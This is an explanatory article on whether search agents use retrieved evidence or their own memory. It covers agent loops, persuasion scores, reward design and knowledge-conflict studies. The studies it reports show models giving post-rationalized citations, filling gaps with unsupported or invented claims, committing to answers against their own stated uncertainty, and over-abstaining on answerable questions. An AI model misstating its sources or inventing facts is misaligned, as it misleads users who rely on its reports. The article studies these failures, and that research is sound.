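# Retrieved Evidence or Model Memory: When Search Agents Stop Using What They Find

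## What does it mean for a search agent's answer to depend on what it retrieved?

A search agent is a language model that can call a search engine while it works on a question. It writes some reasoning, issues a query, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. Without a search engine, a language model can answer only from its parameters (the numerical weights set during training), which contain nothing newer than the training data and little about obscure subjects. Search can fill that gap, but only if the returned text affects what the model writes next. An agent can retrieve a page that states the right fact and still give the answer it would have given without the page.

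Someone who reads only the final answer usually cannot tell whether it came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. Both kinds of run contain queries and passages, and if the model remembered the fact correctly, the answer is the same. Telling them apart requires a clear understanding of what happens at each step and a definition of "depend" that could in principle be measured.

### The agent loop

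Retrieval-augmented generation, an older method, typically runs one search with the user's question as the query and pastes the results into the prompt. A search agent writes its own queries and can search several times. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the ones that scored well. Researchers still compare new agents with Search-R1, as in *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

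The format is ordinary text with tags in it. A short prompt tells the model to reason inside one pair of tags whenever it gets new information, to put a query inside a second pair if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer inside a third. The surrounding software does the rest:

1. The model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) until it closes a query or an answer.
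2. If it closed a query, the software cuts the query out, sends it to the search engine and takes the top results. Jin and colleagues took three passages per search, from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
3. The software wraps those passages in a fourth pair of tags and appends them to the text so far. The model carries on from there, with the question, its own earlier reasoning and the passages all in view.
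4. If the model closed an answer instead, the run ends. If it produced neither, the software inserts a line conceding that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again. After four actions the run stops in any case.

A turn is one round of reasoning, action and returned text, and a rollout is the complete run on one question. *RECON* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes a rollout as s₁, o₁, s₂, o₂, …, s_T, a, where each s is a stretch of the model's reasoning, each o is the text that a search returned, and a is the answer.

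Systems differ in how the agent sends queries and in how much of the retrieved text it sees. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) keeps nearly the same prompt but replaces the query tags with the tool-calling format built into the Qwen3 models. Xu and colleagues put a second, smaller model between the search engine and the agent, so that the agent reads a summary instead of the raw passages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, cut each set of results off at 1,024 tokens. The agent's answer can depend on retrieved text only if that text reached its context, so the part of a page that the software cut off cannot affect the answer.

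Jin and colleagues give an example in which an agent was asked for the city and state where a singer was born. The question identified her only by her women's fragrance, Curious. The agent searched for the fragrance and retrieved a passage that named Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and retrieved a passage that gave McComb, Mississippi. After a third search, for the location of McComb, it correctly answered "McComb, Mississippi". A comparison model with no search engine wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

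The comparison model that answered Houston was trained separately, and nobody asked the search agent to answer without its documents, so this pair can't establish what the agent believed before it searched. The agent's run offers better evidence. The singer's name was missing from the first query but appeared in the second, so it very likely came from the first passage, though the model may also have known it already. The agent had its answer before the third search, which changed nothing. Jin and colleagues interpret that search as self-verification.

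Reinforcement learning of this kind raises or lowers the probability of each token in a rollout according to the score, but many of those tokens come from the search engine rather than the model. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, which excludes them from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 on seven question-answering benchmarks with this mask and 0.343 without it, measured as the fraction of answers that exactly matched the reference.

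With the mask, the model isn't trained to predict the retrieved passages themselves. The agent can still attend to all of them when it writes its next sentence, and training adjusts the probability of that sentence given those passages. The agent can therefore learn either to use the retrieved text or to ignore it, and the loss contains no term for either behavior.

### The prior and retrieval conditioning

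Before a model retrieves anything, it already assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. This distribution, p(answer | question), is the prior. It comes from the model's parameters, so papers also refer to "parametric" knowledge or memory. Once documents enter the context, the model has a new distribution, p(answer | question, documents). Retrieval conditioning is the difference between the two. If changing or removing the documents would not change the distribution, there is no conditioning, however many searches the agent ran.

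For a single answer, the natural measure of that difference is a log-likelihood ratio:

log [ p(answer | question, documents) / p(answer | question) ]

The value is in nats when the logarithms are natural. A positive value means the documents made this answer more likely, a negative value means they made it less likely, and zero means they did not change its probability.

The average of these log ratios over all answers, each weighted by its probability with the documents present, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the whole distribution from the prior. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity the persuasion score of a context. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the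 same kind of ratio to an agent's next reasoning step and query, comparing their probability when the latest results are visible with their probability when the results are masked.

A third quantity, entropy, describes a single distribution. It is the sum of −p log p over the answers, and it measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and log 3, about 1.10 nats, when it splits the probability equally among three.

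Here is an invented example. A question has three candidate answers, A, B and C, and the agent retrieves a document that names B.

| Answer | Prior | With the document | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.04 | −2.53 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03 | 0.27 | |

The document roughly triples the probability of B, which gives the log ratio of 1.14. The KL divergence is the sum of each log ratio multiplied by the probability in the third column: 1.074 for B, minus 0.101 for A, minus 0.046 for C, or about 0.93 nats. The model initially spread its probability across the three answers, slightly favoring A, but put nearly all of it on B after reading the document.

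A second model has the same prior and ignores the document. Its distribution stays at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so every log ratio is zero, the KL divergence is zero and the entropy is still 1.03. If it always gives its most likely answer, it answers A, even though the document in its context names B. If it instead samples from its distribution, as agents do during training, it answers B in 30% of runs, and those runs look like successful retrieval.

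Entropy is the least informative of the three measures for this purpose because it shows how certain the model is, but not which answer it favours. If a document names A rather than B and moves the model to 0.94 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.02 for C, the entropy falls to 0.27, exactly as before, although the model has moved towards the answer it already preferred. If a document merely swaps the probabilities of A and B, the most likely answer changes and the KL divergence is a modest 0.10, but the entropy stays the same. The individual log ratios show which answers became more likely.

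Du and colleagues show that the persuasion score, which is a KL divergence, equals the drop in entropy when both are averaged over all the contexts a model might see. In a single case the two can differ, as in the table, where the KL divergence is 0.93 and the entropy falls by 0.76.

Because nobody can list every possible answer, Du and colleagues approximated the answer distribution by the model's probabilities for the next token alone. They note that sampling many full outputs would be more precise but would take much more computation. They also checked whether high scores go with a model adopting what the context says. Using a 6.9-billion-parameter model and 122 topics, they compared contexts that changed the model's answer to their own with contexts that left its original answer in place. The contexts that changed the answer had significantly higher scores in 59% of topics for open questions,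 but in only 34% for yes-or-no questions. So the KL divergence measures how much a context moved the model, which is not quite the same as whether the model adopted the context's answer. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) therefore proposes a targeted score that tracks movement towards a particular answer.

A search agent repeats retrieved facts in its own writing, which creates a difficulty that a single question with a single document does not have. In the fragrance run, the agent's reasoning repeats the name Britney Spears after the first search, so deleting all the passages but keeping the reasoning would leave the name in place. "Without the documents" can therefore mean either a fresh attempt with no retrieval or a finished rollout with the passages blanked out, and these two baselines can differ. In the strict sense, the prior is the baseline from the fresh attempt.

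### Searched, correct, supported, evidence-grounded

Discussions of search agents tend to conflate four descriptions of an answer. The agent searched if it issued at least one query. The answer is correct if it matches the truth or, in practice, the reference answer. It is supported if the retrieved text backs it. It is evidence-grounded if the model gave it because of the content of the retrieved text. An answer that the model would have given without the text is prior-based.

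An evidence-grounded answer is always supported, and a supported answer requires a search. Correctness is independent of the other properties, so eight combinations are possible. The table shows them for the fragrance question. The first row is the comparison model's real answer, and the other rows are invented.

| Searched | Correct | Supported | Evidence-grounded | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | The model answers "Houston" from memory. |
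| no | yes | no | no | The model remembers McComb and says so. |
| yes | no | no | no | The search returns a page that gives McComb; the agent answers "Houston" all the same. |
| yes | yes | no | no | The search returns pages about other perfumes; the agent answers "McComb" from memory. |
| yes | yes | yes | no | The search returns a page that gives McComb; the agent answers "McComb", as it would have done without the page. |
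| yes | yes | yes | yes | The agent had leaned towards Houston, reads the page and answers "McComb". |
| yes | no | yes | no | A mistaken page gives Houston, which happens to match the agent's own wrong belief. |
| yes | no | yes | yes | A mistaken page gives New Orleans; the agent had no such idea and repeats it. |

The last row is a reminder that grounding is no guarantee of truth. An agent that follows its documents inherits their errors.

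The fourth row, a correct answer after a search that found nothing useful, is fairly common. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, took 9,000 training questions from three standard datasets and checked whether the 2018 Wikipedia copy contained the documents needed to answer each one. It lacked them for 3,321 questions, yet a Search-R1 agent answered 1,697 of these correctly in at least one rollout and 831 in every rollout. Some of these answers may have had support from pages that the datasets' annotators did not list, and others may have been lucky guesses. Memory is still the obvious explanation for most of them, and the one Zhao and colleagues favour.

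Liu and colleagues instead measure the fraction of correct answers that came from rollouts with a hit, meaning that at least one search result contained the correct answer as a string. They call this fraction the grounded share. For a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent, it averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks, so nearly a quarter of the correct answers came from rollouts without a hit. Some of that quarter is an artefact of string matching, because a passage that settles a yes-or-no question seldom contains the word "yes".

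Grounded share measures less than its name suggests. A hit shows that the retrieved text contained the answer, which is only a rough sign of support. Liu and colleagues caution that a passage can mention an answer without supporting it. The measure also doesn't distinguish the fifth row of the table from the sixth. In both rows, the agent searched successfully and gave a correct, supported answer, and they differ only in what the agent would have said without the retrieved text.

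*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for citations. It defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Earlier evaluations had mostly checked only for support. In the paper's example, a model that learned the capital of Germany in training is asked to name it, finds a retrieved document that says Berlin, and cites that document. The citation is correct, but the document had no part in producing the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalization. A second document in the example says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. It doesn't support the answer, but a string check of the kind Liu and colleagues use would count it as a hit.

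Agents trained to search also produce unfaithful citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared three such agents with the model they started from and found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. None of the agents did better than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

Two kinds of case fit the four labels badly. In the first, the retrieved text changes the answer but doesn't support it. Suppose a passage about the perfume mentions a launch party in New York, and the agent gives New York as the singer's birthplace. The KL divergence would be large, so retrieval conditioning is high, but nothing in the passage indicates that the singer was born there. The agent has misread the passage, so its answer is neither prior-based nor evidence-grounded.

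In the other case, memory and document agree. The invented document that names A raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.94. A model that always gives its most likely answer outputs A with or without the document, so the answer is prior-based by the definition above. Yet the document had an effect, with a log ratio of 0.63 for A and a KL divergence of 0.47, and a model that samples its answers would now output A far more often. Dependence is a matter of degree, and the two labels are less clear-cut when the document confirms the prior than when it contradicts it.

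### What the training reward registers

The reward in Search-R1 measures only one of the four properties. It is an outcome reward, equal to 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A widely used way to train on such scores is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the two algorithms tried in Search-R1. The agent produces several rollouts for the same question, five in the paper's experiments. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training then makes the tokens the model wrote in correct rollouts more likely and those it wrote in wrong ones less likely. If all five are correct, or all five wrong, every advantage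 is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. Within a rollout, every token the model wrote gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a well-aimed query, a pointless one or the answer itself. The two correct rollouts also both receive +1.22 even if one took its answer from a retrieved passage and the other ignored the same passage and answered from memory.

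## What does a model fall back on when it stops using the documents?

A rollout that ignores its retrieved passages still ends in an answer. If the passages have no effect on the distribution over answers, that answer comes from the model's prior, the question, and whatever the agent has already written.

This argument works by elimination, so it applies to any language model, whatever its architecture. It does not establish how often agents reach this state or whether the resulting answers are wrong.

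The agent's own writing can contain information from the documents or from the model's memory. Once the agent in the fragrance run had repeated Britney Spears's name in its reasoning, it could ignore the first passage and still benefit from it. But *Hi-Q* (2026), which splits a multi-step question into smaller queries, reports that GPT-5 often wrote "bridge entities" into those queries that no search had returned. These are the intermediate names that link one step to the next, as Britney Spears does in the fragrance question. A remembered name in a query also affects which pages come back, so the agent may later find support for something it had only recalled.

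Reasoning can also change what a model recalls. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared three models on factual questions without documents, with reasoning on and off, and argues that reasoning helps models recall knowledge already stored in their parameters. A fair test of an agent's prior should therefore let the model reason before it answers, as the agent does.

A model can make a mistake with a document in front of it without falling back on memory. *MemoReason* (2026) gave models fictitious variants of real documents, and the models' accuracy fell. If they had been reciting from memory, their wrong answers should have matched the facts in the original documents. Only about 1% of OLMo-3 7B-Think's 994 failures on reasoning questions matched. Memory seems to have helped the models reason about familiar material rather than supplying the answer.

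### Guesses and famous names

A model's prior includes guesses as well as remembered facts, and on some questions a guess is often right. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) asked six frontier models questions about a document collection without showing them any documents, and told them to guess if unsure. Random guessing would have answered about 3% of the questions correctly, all of them yes/no or other two-way choices. The models scored above 50% on those types, so some of their correct answers must have come from memory.

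A question that asks for a name has far more possible answers. A model might plausibly guess the most famous entity of the right type. The comparison model that named Beyoncé in the fragrance question may have done this, but one example can't show why it chose her.

The closest systematic evidence comes from text labelling. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about a named person and asked for the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to choose "cannot determine" otherwise. Some texts contained none of these facts, only details such as the person having joined a community choir.

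GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models, gave a celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the name was the celebrity's than when it was invented. The increase was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. These increases occurred only for people the model recognised. Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a check against an encyclopedia would have passed nearly all of them.

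Here, a famous name in the text prompts the model to recall facts associated with it. Choosing a famous person when the question names nobody is a somewhat different behavior, so it remains a reasonable conjecture that search agents do this.

### Partial use of a document

An agent can also use a document partially. A simple mixture illustrates this with the invented question from earlier, which had candidate answers A, B and C and a document that named B. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1, and give each answer the probability

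p = w × (probability with the document) + (1 − w) × (prior probability)

At w = 1 the document has its full effect, and at w = 0 it has none. Real models don't necessarily combine the two distributions this way.

| w | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Chance that five samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 73% |

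The last column gives the chance that five independent samples all produce the same answer, whichever it is. At w = 0, this chance is 0.50⁵ + 0.30⁵ + 0.20⁵, or about 0.034. As the document loses influence, repeated rollouts on the same question start to give different answers.

If an agent always gave its most likely answer, most of this change would not show in its output. B is more likely than A whenever w is above about 0.18, so at w = 0.2 the agent still answers B, even though four-fifths of the weight is on the prior.

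The disagreement at w = 0 also depends on the prior being spread across the answers. If the prior instead gives A 0.95, B 0.03 and C 0.02, five samples that ignore the document agree 77% of the time, slightly more often than five samples that use it fully. When they agree, the answer is nearly always A. With this prior, B overtakes A only when w exceeds about 0.51. Agreement between samples shows how concentrated the distribution is, but that concentration can come from a document or from memory.

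### How good is the prior?

How much accuracy a model loses by falling back on memory depends on how much it knows. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) ran two models closed-book (without retrieval) on 3,869 questions from five benchmarks commonly used for search agents. Exact match was 36.65% for an unspecified version of DeepSeek and 18.58% for Qwen3-32B.

Those figures leave out 256 questions that an agent in the same study answered without searching. Cai and colleagues removed these questions because they treated them as solvable from memory, although an agent can skip the search and still answer wrongly. Of the 256, 182 came from PopQA and only 12 from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, though each benchmark had contributed 1,000 questions.

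On the same 3,869 questions, Qwen3-32B scored 31.38% when it searched as a single agent, about 13 points above its closed-book result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.24% with search, barely above the 36.65% that the unnamed DeepSeek model scored without it. These may be different models, so the gap doesn't reliably measure what search added. Still, an agent built on a model that recalls this much could ignore many of its documents and lose little accuracy on these benchmarks.

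Cai and colleagues take DeepSeek's score as a sign that its training data overlapped substantially with the benchmarks. They may be right, but the questions are about facts in Wikipedia, which a model can learn without seeing the questions. Either way, newer models tend to need the documents less. On MuSiQue, *Hi-Q* reports a closed-book exact match of 25.0% for GPT-5 and 13.1% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

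Models recall much less about subjects that their training data rarely mentions. Mallen and colleagues showed this in 2023 in the paper that introduced PopQA, and the problem still matters in specialised fields. *KrishokChat* (2026) tested models closed-book on Bengali farming questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, recommended a correct treatment in 43.64% of cases, and two smaller models did so in only 12% to 13%. An agent that ignored its documents on these questions would usually give a farmer the wrong advice.

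The strongest current models recall a good deal more on general factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book benchmark from October 2026, covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. This version leaves out questions that models already answered too easily, so the figure isn't comparable with scores on earlier versions.

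### Confident, mistaken or undecided

Only some priors are uncertain. A model can put nearly all its probability on the right answer, put nearly all of it on a wrong one, or spread it over several. Falling back on the prior does no harm in the first case, repeats the same error in the second, and produces answers that vary from run to run in the third.

Calibration describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right. A well-calibrated model can still have a confident but mistaken prior on one question, as long as such mistakes are as rare as its stated confidence implies.

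Good calibration in one field doesn't guarantee it in another. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that calibration learned on mathematics transferred poorly to factual questions, and vice versa.

*AA-Omniscience* measures what a model does when it doesn't answer correctly. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The benchmark also reports a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

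If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits its description, these figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 is right on 68% of questions and wrong on 22%, while Gemini 4 Carbon is right on only about 59% but wrong on about 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gives a wrong answer on roughly two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. If a search agent stopped using its documents, it would give more correct answers with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Gemini 4 Carbon, but also far more false ones.

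When the benchmark launched, different models already led on accuracy and hallucination rate: Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the models tested, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

### Why an undecided model still answers

The software picks a token at every step, whether the most likely one has a probability of 0.99 or 0.10, so a model keeps writing even when its probability is spread over many tokens. "I don't know" is another possible output with its own probability. If the model assigns it 5% and the software samples from the distribution, the model will abstain in about 5% of runs, however evenly it divides the remaining 95% among answers A, B and C.

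Training often favours guessing as well. Under Search-R1's outcome reward, abstaining earns 0. If B is correct, sampling from the undecided prior in the table earns an average of 0.30, so guessing is the better policy even though it is wrong 70% of the time. Training can reward abstention, but not with an exact-match reward alone.

Incentives written into the prompt have a similar effect. When Wang and Song added a sentence promising a bonus for every specific label, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna filled gaps from memory rose by 12.4 points. A warning that the project would remove inaccurate annotators raised the rate by 8.7 points, even though the accurate response in this task was to report that the text contained no answer.

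Agents also answer when their own writing shows that the question is still open. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on games, visual puzzles and household tasks in simulated kitchens. In one task, an agent lifts cups one at a time to find a hidden cylinder. Before each action, it writes down the answers it still considers possible, such as cups 2 and 4. Its instructions were to commit to an answer only once the evidence identified it.

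Sin and colleagues looked at turns on which the evidence was insufficient and the agent itself still listed several possible answers. The untrained base models committed to one anyway on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the benchmark. In the games and visual puzzles, a simulator calculated exactly which answers remained possible, so no other model had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

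Other early answers occurred because the agent had settled on an answer before its observations justified it. On the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, the agent's line already named a single answer in 38% to 72% of the base models' early commitments. When the software prompted the agent to check whether the evidence identified the answer, it usually repeated itself, and it continued gathering evidence in only 2% to 17% of the episodes checked.

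In these games, the agents searched for a hidden cylinder rather than through documents. The simulator hid the cylinder anew in each game, so the model could not have learned its location in training. The study shows agents answering too early, but it does not measure how often they answer from remembered facts. A search agent that stops early may also be able to answer with something plausible it remembers.

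### When the search results are not enough

An agent can also fall back on its prior because the documents do not settle the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. That answer need not be correct, so a reader can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. They used a model to label question-and-context pairs after it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

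The models that Joren and colleagues studied, all from 2024 or earlier, answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even when the context was insufficient. The researchers attribute most of this to knowledge from training, but some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without any context. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. In other cases, the model took part of the answer from the context and the rest from memory.

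One of their examples asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the actresses in the film but not their roles in the series. A model can take the name from the context and the role from memory. The answer then depends on the retrieved text but isn't fully supported by it, so neither "evidence-grounded" nor "prior-based" describes it well. Multi-step searches are especially prone to this, because an agent can find documents for one step and rely on memory for the next.

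Retrieved text also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Abstaining less is desirable when the retrieved text answers the question, but the models often gave wrong answers when it did not. Joren and colleagues suggest that simply having text to read may make a model more confident.

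*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and identify what it did not cover reduced the rates to 0% and 6%.

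This was a small pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, and the rates depended on the model that judged the answers. With a stronger judge, the two rates rose to 85% and 93% without the instruction, and to 2% and 9% with it. The instruction had a large effect under either judge. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reached a similar result for small models when evidence was missing, but found that prompts to abstain failed when the context was misleading.

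The basic Search-R1 prompt doesn't restrict the answer to the search results, so it resembles Mohammadi's condition without the instruction. By contrast, the prompt for the search sub-agents in Cai and colleagues' system forbids answering from memory and requires another search when the evidence is insufficient.

A model told to answer only from context may stop using its own knowledge altogether. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model this instruction with three true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any passages, under a necessarily different instruction. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without context, but replied that it did not have enough information when given ordinary search results that lacked the answer.

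*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models filled gaps in the documents with plausible but unsupported statements. Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at declining to answer, but it also declined some questions that it could have answered from the text.

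## When does a model follow the document, and when its own memory?

When a document and a model's memory agree, researchers can't tell from the answer which one the model used. They therefore create knowledge conflicts, in which the document gives a different answer from the one in the model's memory. For example, if a document states that the capital of Poland is London, the answer "London" shows that the model followed the document, while "Warsaw" shows that it relied on its memory.

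The results of these experiments seem to contradict each other. In some, models ignored the documents they were given, and in others they accepted almost any false claim. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers wrote the false documents and what they asked the models to do with them.

### Three early experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by entity substitution. Their software took a passage that answered a question and replaced every occurrence of the answer with another name of the same type. A passage on the First World War then stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in April 1917. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

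M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

A ratio of 0 means the model never gave the remembered answer, and a ratio of 1 means it never gave the answer in the altered passage. The ratio excludes answers that matched neither.

The researchers mainly tested versions of T5, an older text-generating model, which they trained to answer questions from a passage. When the passage was altered, a version trained on general questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. The versions ranged from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and larger ones relied more on memory.

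In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) thought the altered passages themselves might explain this. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA that also mentions the Washington Monument, the passage no longer makes sense, and the rest of it still suggests Washington.

They therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage from scratch for each false answer:

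1. Each model answered a question without documents and wrote a passage in support of its answer.
2. ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage in support of a different answer.
3. Another model checked that each passage really supported its answer.
4. The tested model answered again with its own passage in view, and the researchers dropped the question if its answer changed.

The last step removed beliefs that the model held only weakly. GPT-4 changed its answer on 3.9% of the PopQA questions at this step, and Vicuna-33B on 16.6%.

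When names in a passage were substituted, the models tended to keep their remembered answers, as Longpre and colleagues had found. When the only evidence was a coherent passage supporting a false answer, they usually adopted that answer, even though the filter had left only their firmer beliefs. When they saw two passages, one supporting each answer, they again tended to choose the answer they remembered, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias.

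*ClashEval* (2024) separated the cases in which only the document was right from those in which only the model's prior was right.

| Model | Followed a correct document when its prior was wrong | Followed a wrong document when its prior was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

All five models followed correct documents much more often than wrong ones. A likely reason is that models' correct beliefs tend to be harder to change than their mistaken ones.

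Bayes' rule offers a rough way to reconcile the three experiments. For a reader who weighs both sources rationally,

odds of the document's answer after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a passage would be if its answer were true than if the remembered answer were true. Suppose a reader remembers Warsaw with 99% confidence, gives London the other 1%, and then finds a passage that says London. A garbled passage with a ratio of 5 raises London to only about 5%, but a coherent one with a ratio of 500 raises it to about 83%. If the reader had started with only 60% confidence in Warsaw, even the garbled passage would raise London from 40% to about 77%.

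These numbers are invented, and a language model may not weigh evidence this way. Still, the rule fits the broad pattern, in which incoherent passages change few answers, coherent ones change many, and firm memories are harder to overturn than weak ones. It accounts less well for the effects of changing the instructions or the wording of the question.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Most of this research tested models only on answering questions from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts fixed and varied the task. To test each model's memory, they asked it about each possible answer in several wordings, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative.

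They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact carved them, a passage that attributes them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, while one that attributes them to a dance party is implausible.

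The conflict made little difference when the task was to copy the relevant sentence, but much more when the model had to answer the question itself. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the passage, however absurd. Told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, was about 31 percentage points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its belief than when the passage matched it. Sun and colleagues describe this gap as the largest of any model, but their results include a larger one: Qwen2.5-14B fell from 87.4% to 41.6%.

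In another task, the model had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 71.8% when the passage implausibly contradicted that belief, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.2 therefore relied too much on the passage in this task and too much on memory when it was supposed to use the passage, so it makes little sense to call it either stubborn or gullible.

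In the memory task, plausible passages were clearly more misleading than implausible ones. In the passage-only task, the direction of the effect differed between models. Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's answer for 70.2% of plausible contradictions and 41.6% of implausible ones, while Mistral-7B did so for 28.5% of plausible contradictions and 38.2% of implausible ones.

Adding an explanation to a plausible passage made models rely on the passage more, whether or not they should have. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% when it had to use the passage, but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% when it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Sun and colleagues also repeated the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition raised accuracy at least as much in the first task and lowered it less in the second.

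Stronger instructions had no consistent benefit. Replacing "Try to answer based on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average score from 45.7% to 49.5%, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2% to 30.8%. By contrast, a one-sentence instruction in Mohammadi's pilot almost stopped models from filling gaps in the reference material. Leaving a gap unfilled may be easier for a model than disregarding a remembered answer that conflicts with the document.

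The instruction test also shows how unstable such measurements can be. In the main results for the passage-only task, Mistral-7B scored 65.3% for agreeing passages and 28.5% for plausible contradictions. With neutral wording in the instruction test, the figures were 44.8% and 57.5%. Sun and colleagues write that the relative pattern held across wordings, but for this task the order reversed.

A model that grades answers faces the same conflict. Sun and colleagues describe a response that repeated a passage's absurd advice on toothache, including a few drops of motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response wrong, even though it matched the reference answer, that people can treat a toothache at home, and the grading instructions ruled out fact-checking. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans' agreement with each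 other was 0.90.

### Which details change the outcome?

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on much simpler conflicts. A typical prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 218 countries with false capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. For each prompt, they recorded whether the model favoured the remembered answer or the one in the text.

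| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A larger model | More answers from memory; the rank correlation with size was 0.53 over all models and averaged 0.85 for the Qwen3 base models |
| A country that people write about more often | More answers from memory in 17 of the 31 models, but no effect in Qwen3-32B |
| A coherent passage of about 120 tokens in place of one false sentence | More answers from the text in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points (median 19) |
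| The false sentence twice instead of once | The text's answer in 85% to 97% of prompts, for every size of Pythia model |
| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" in place of the question | Qwen3-14B's answers from memory rose from 0% to 95% |
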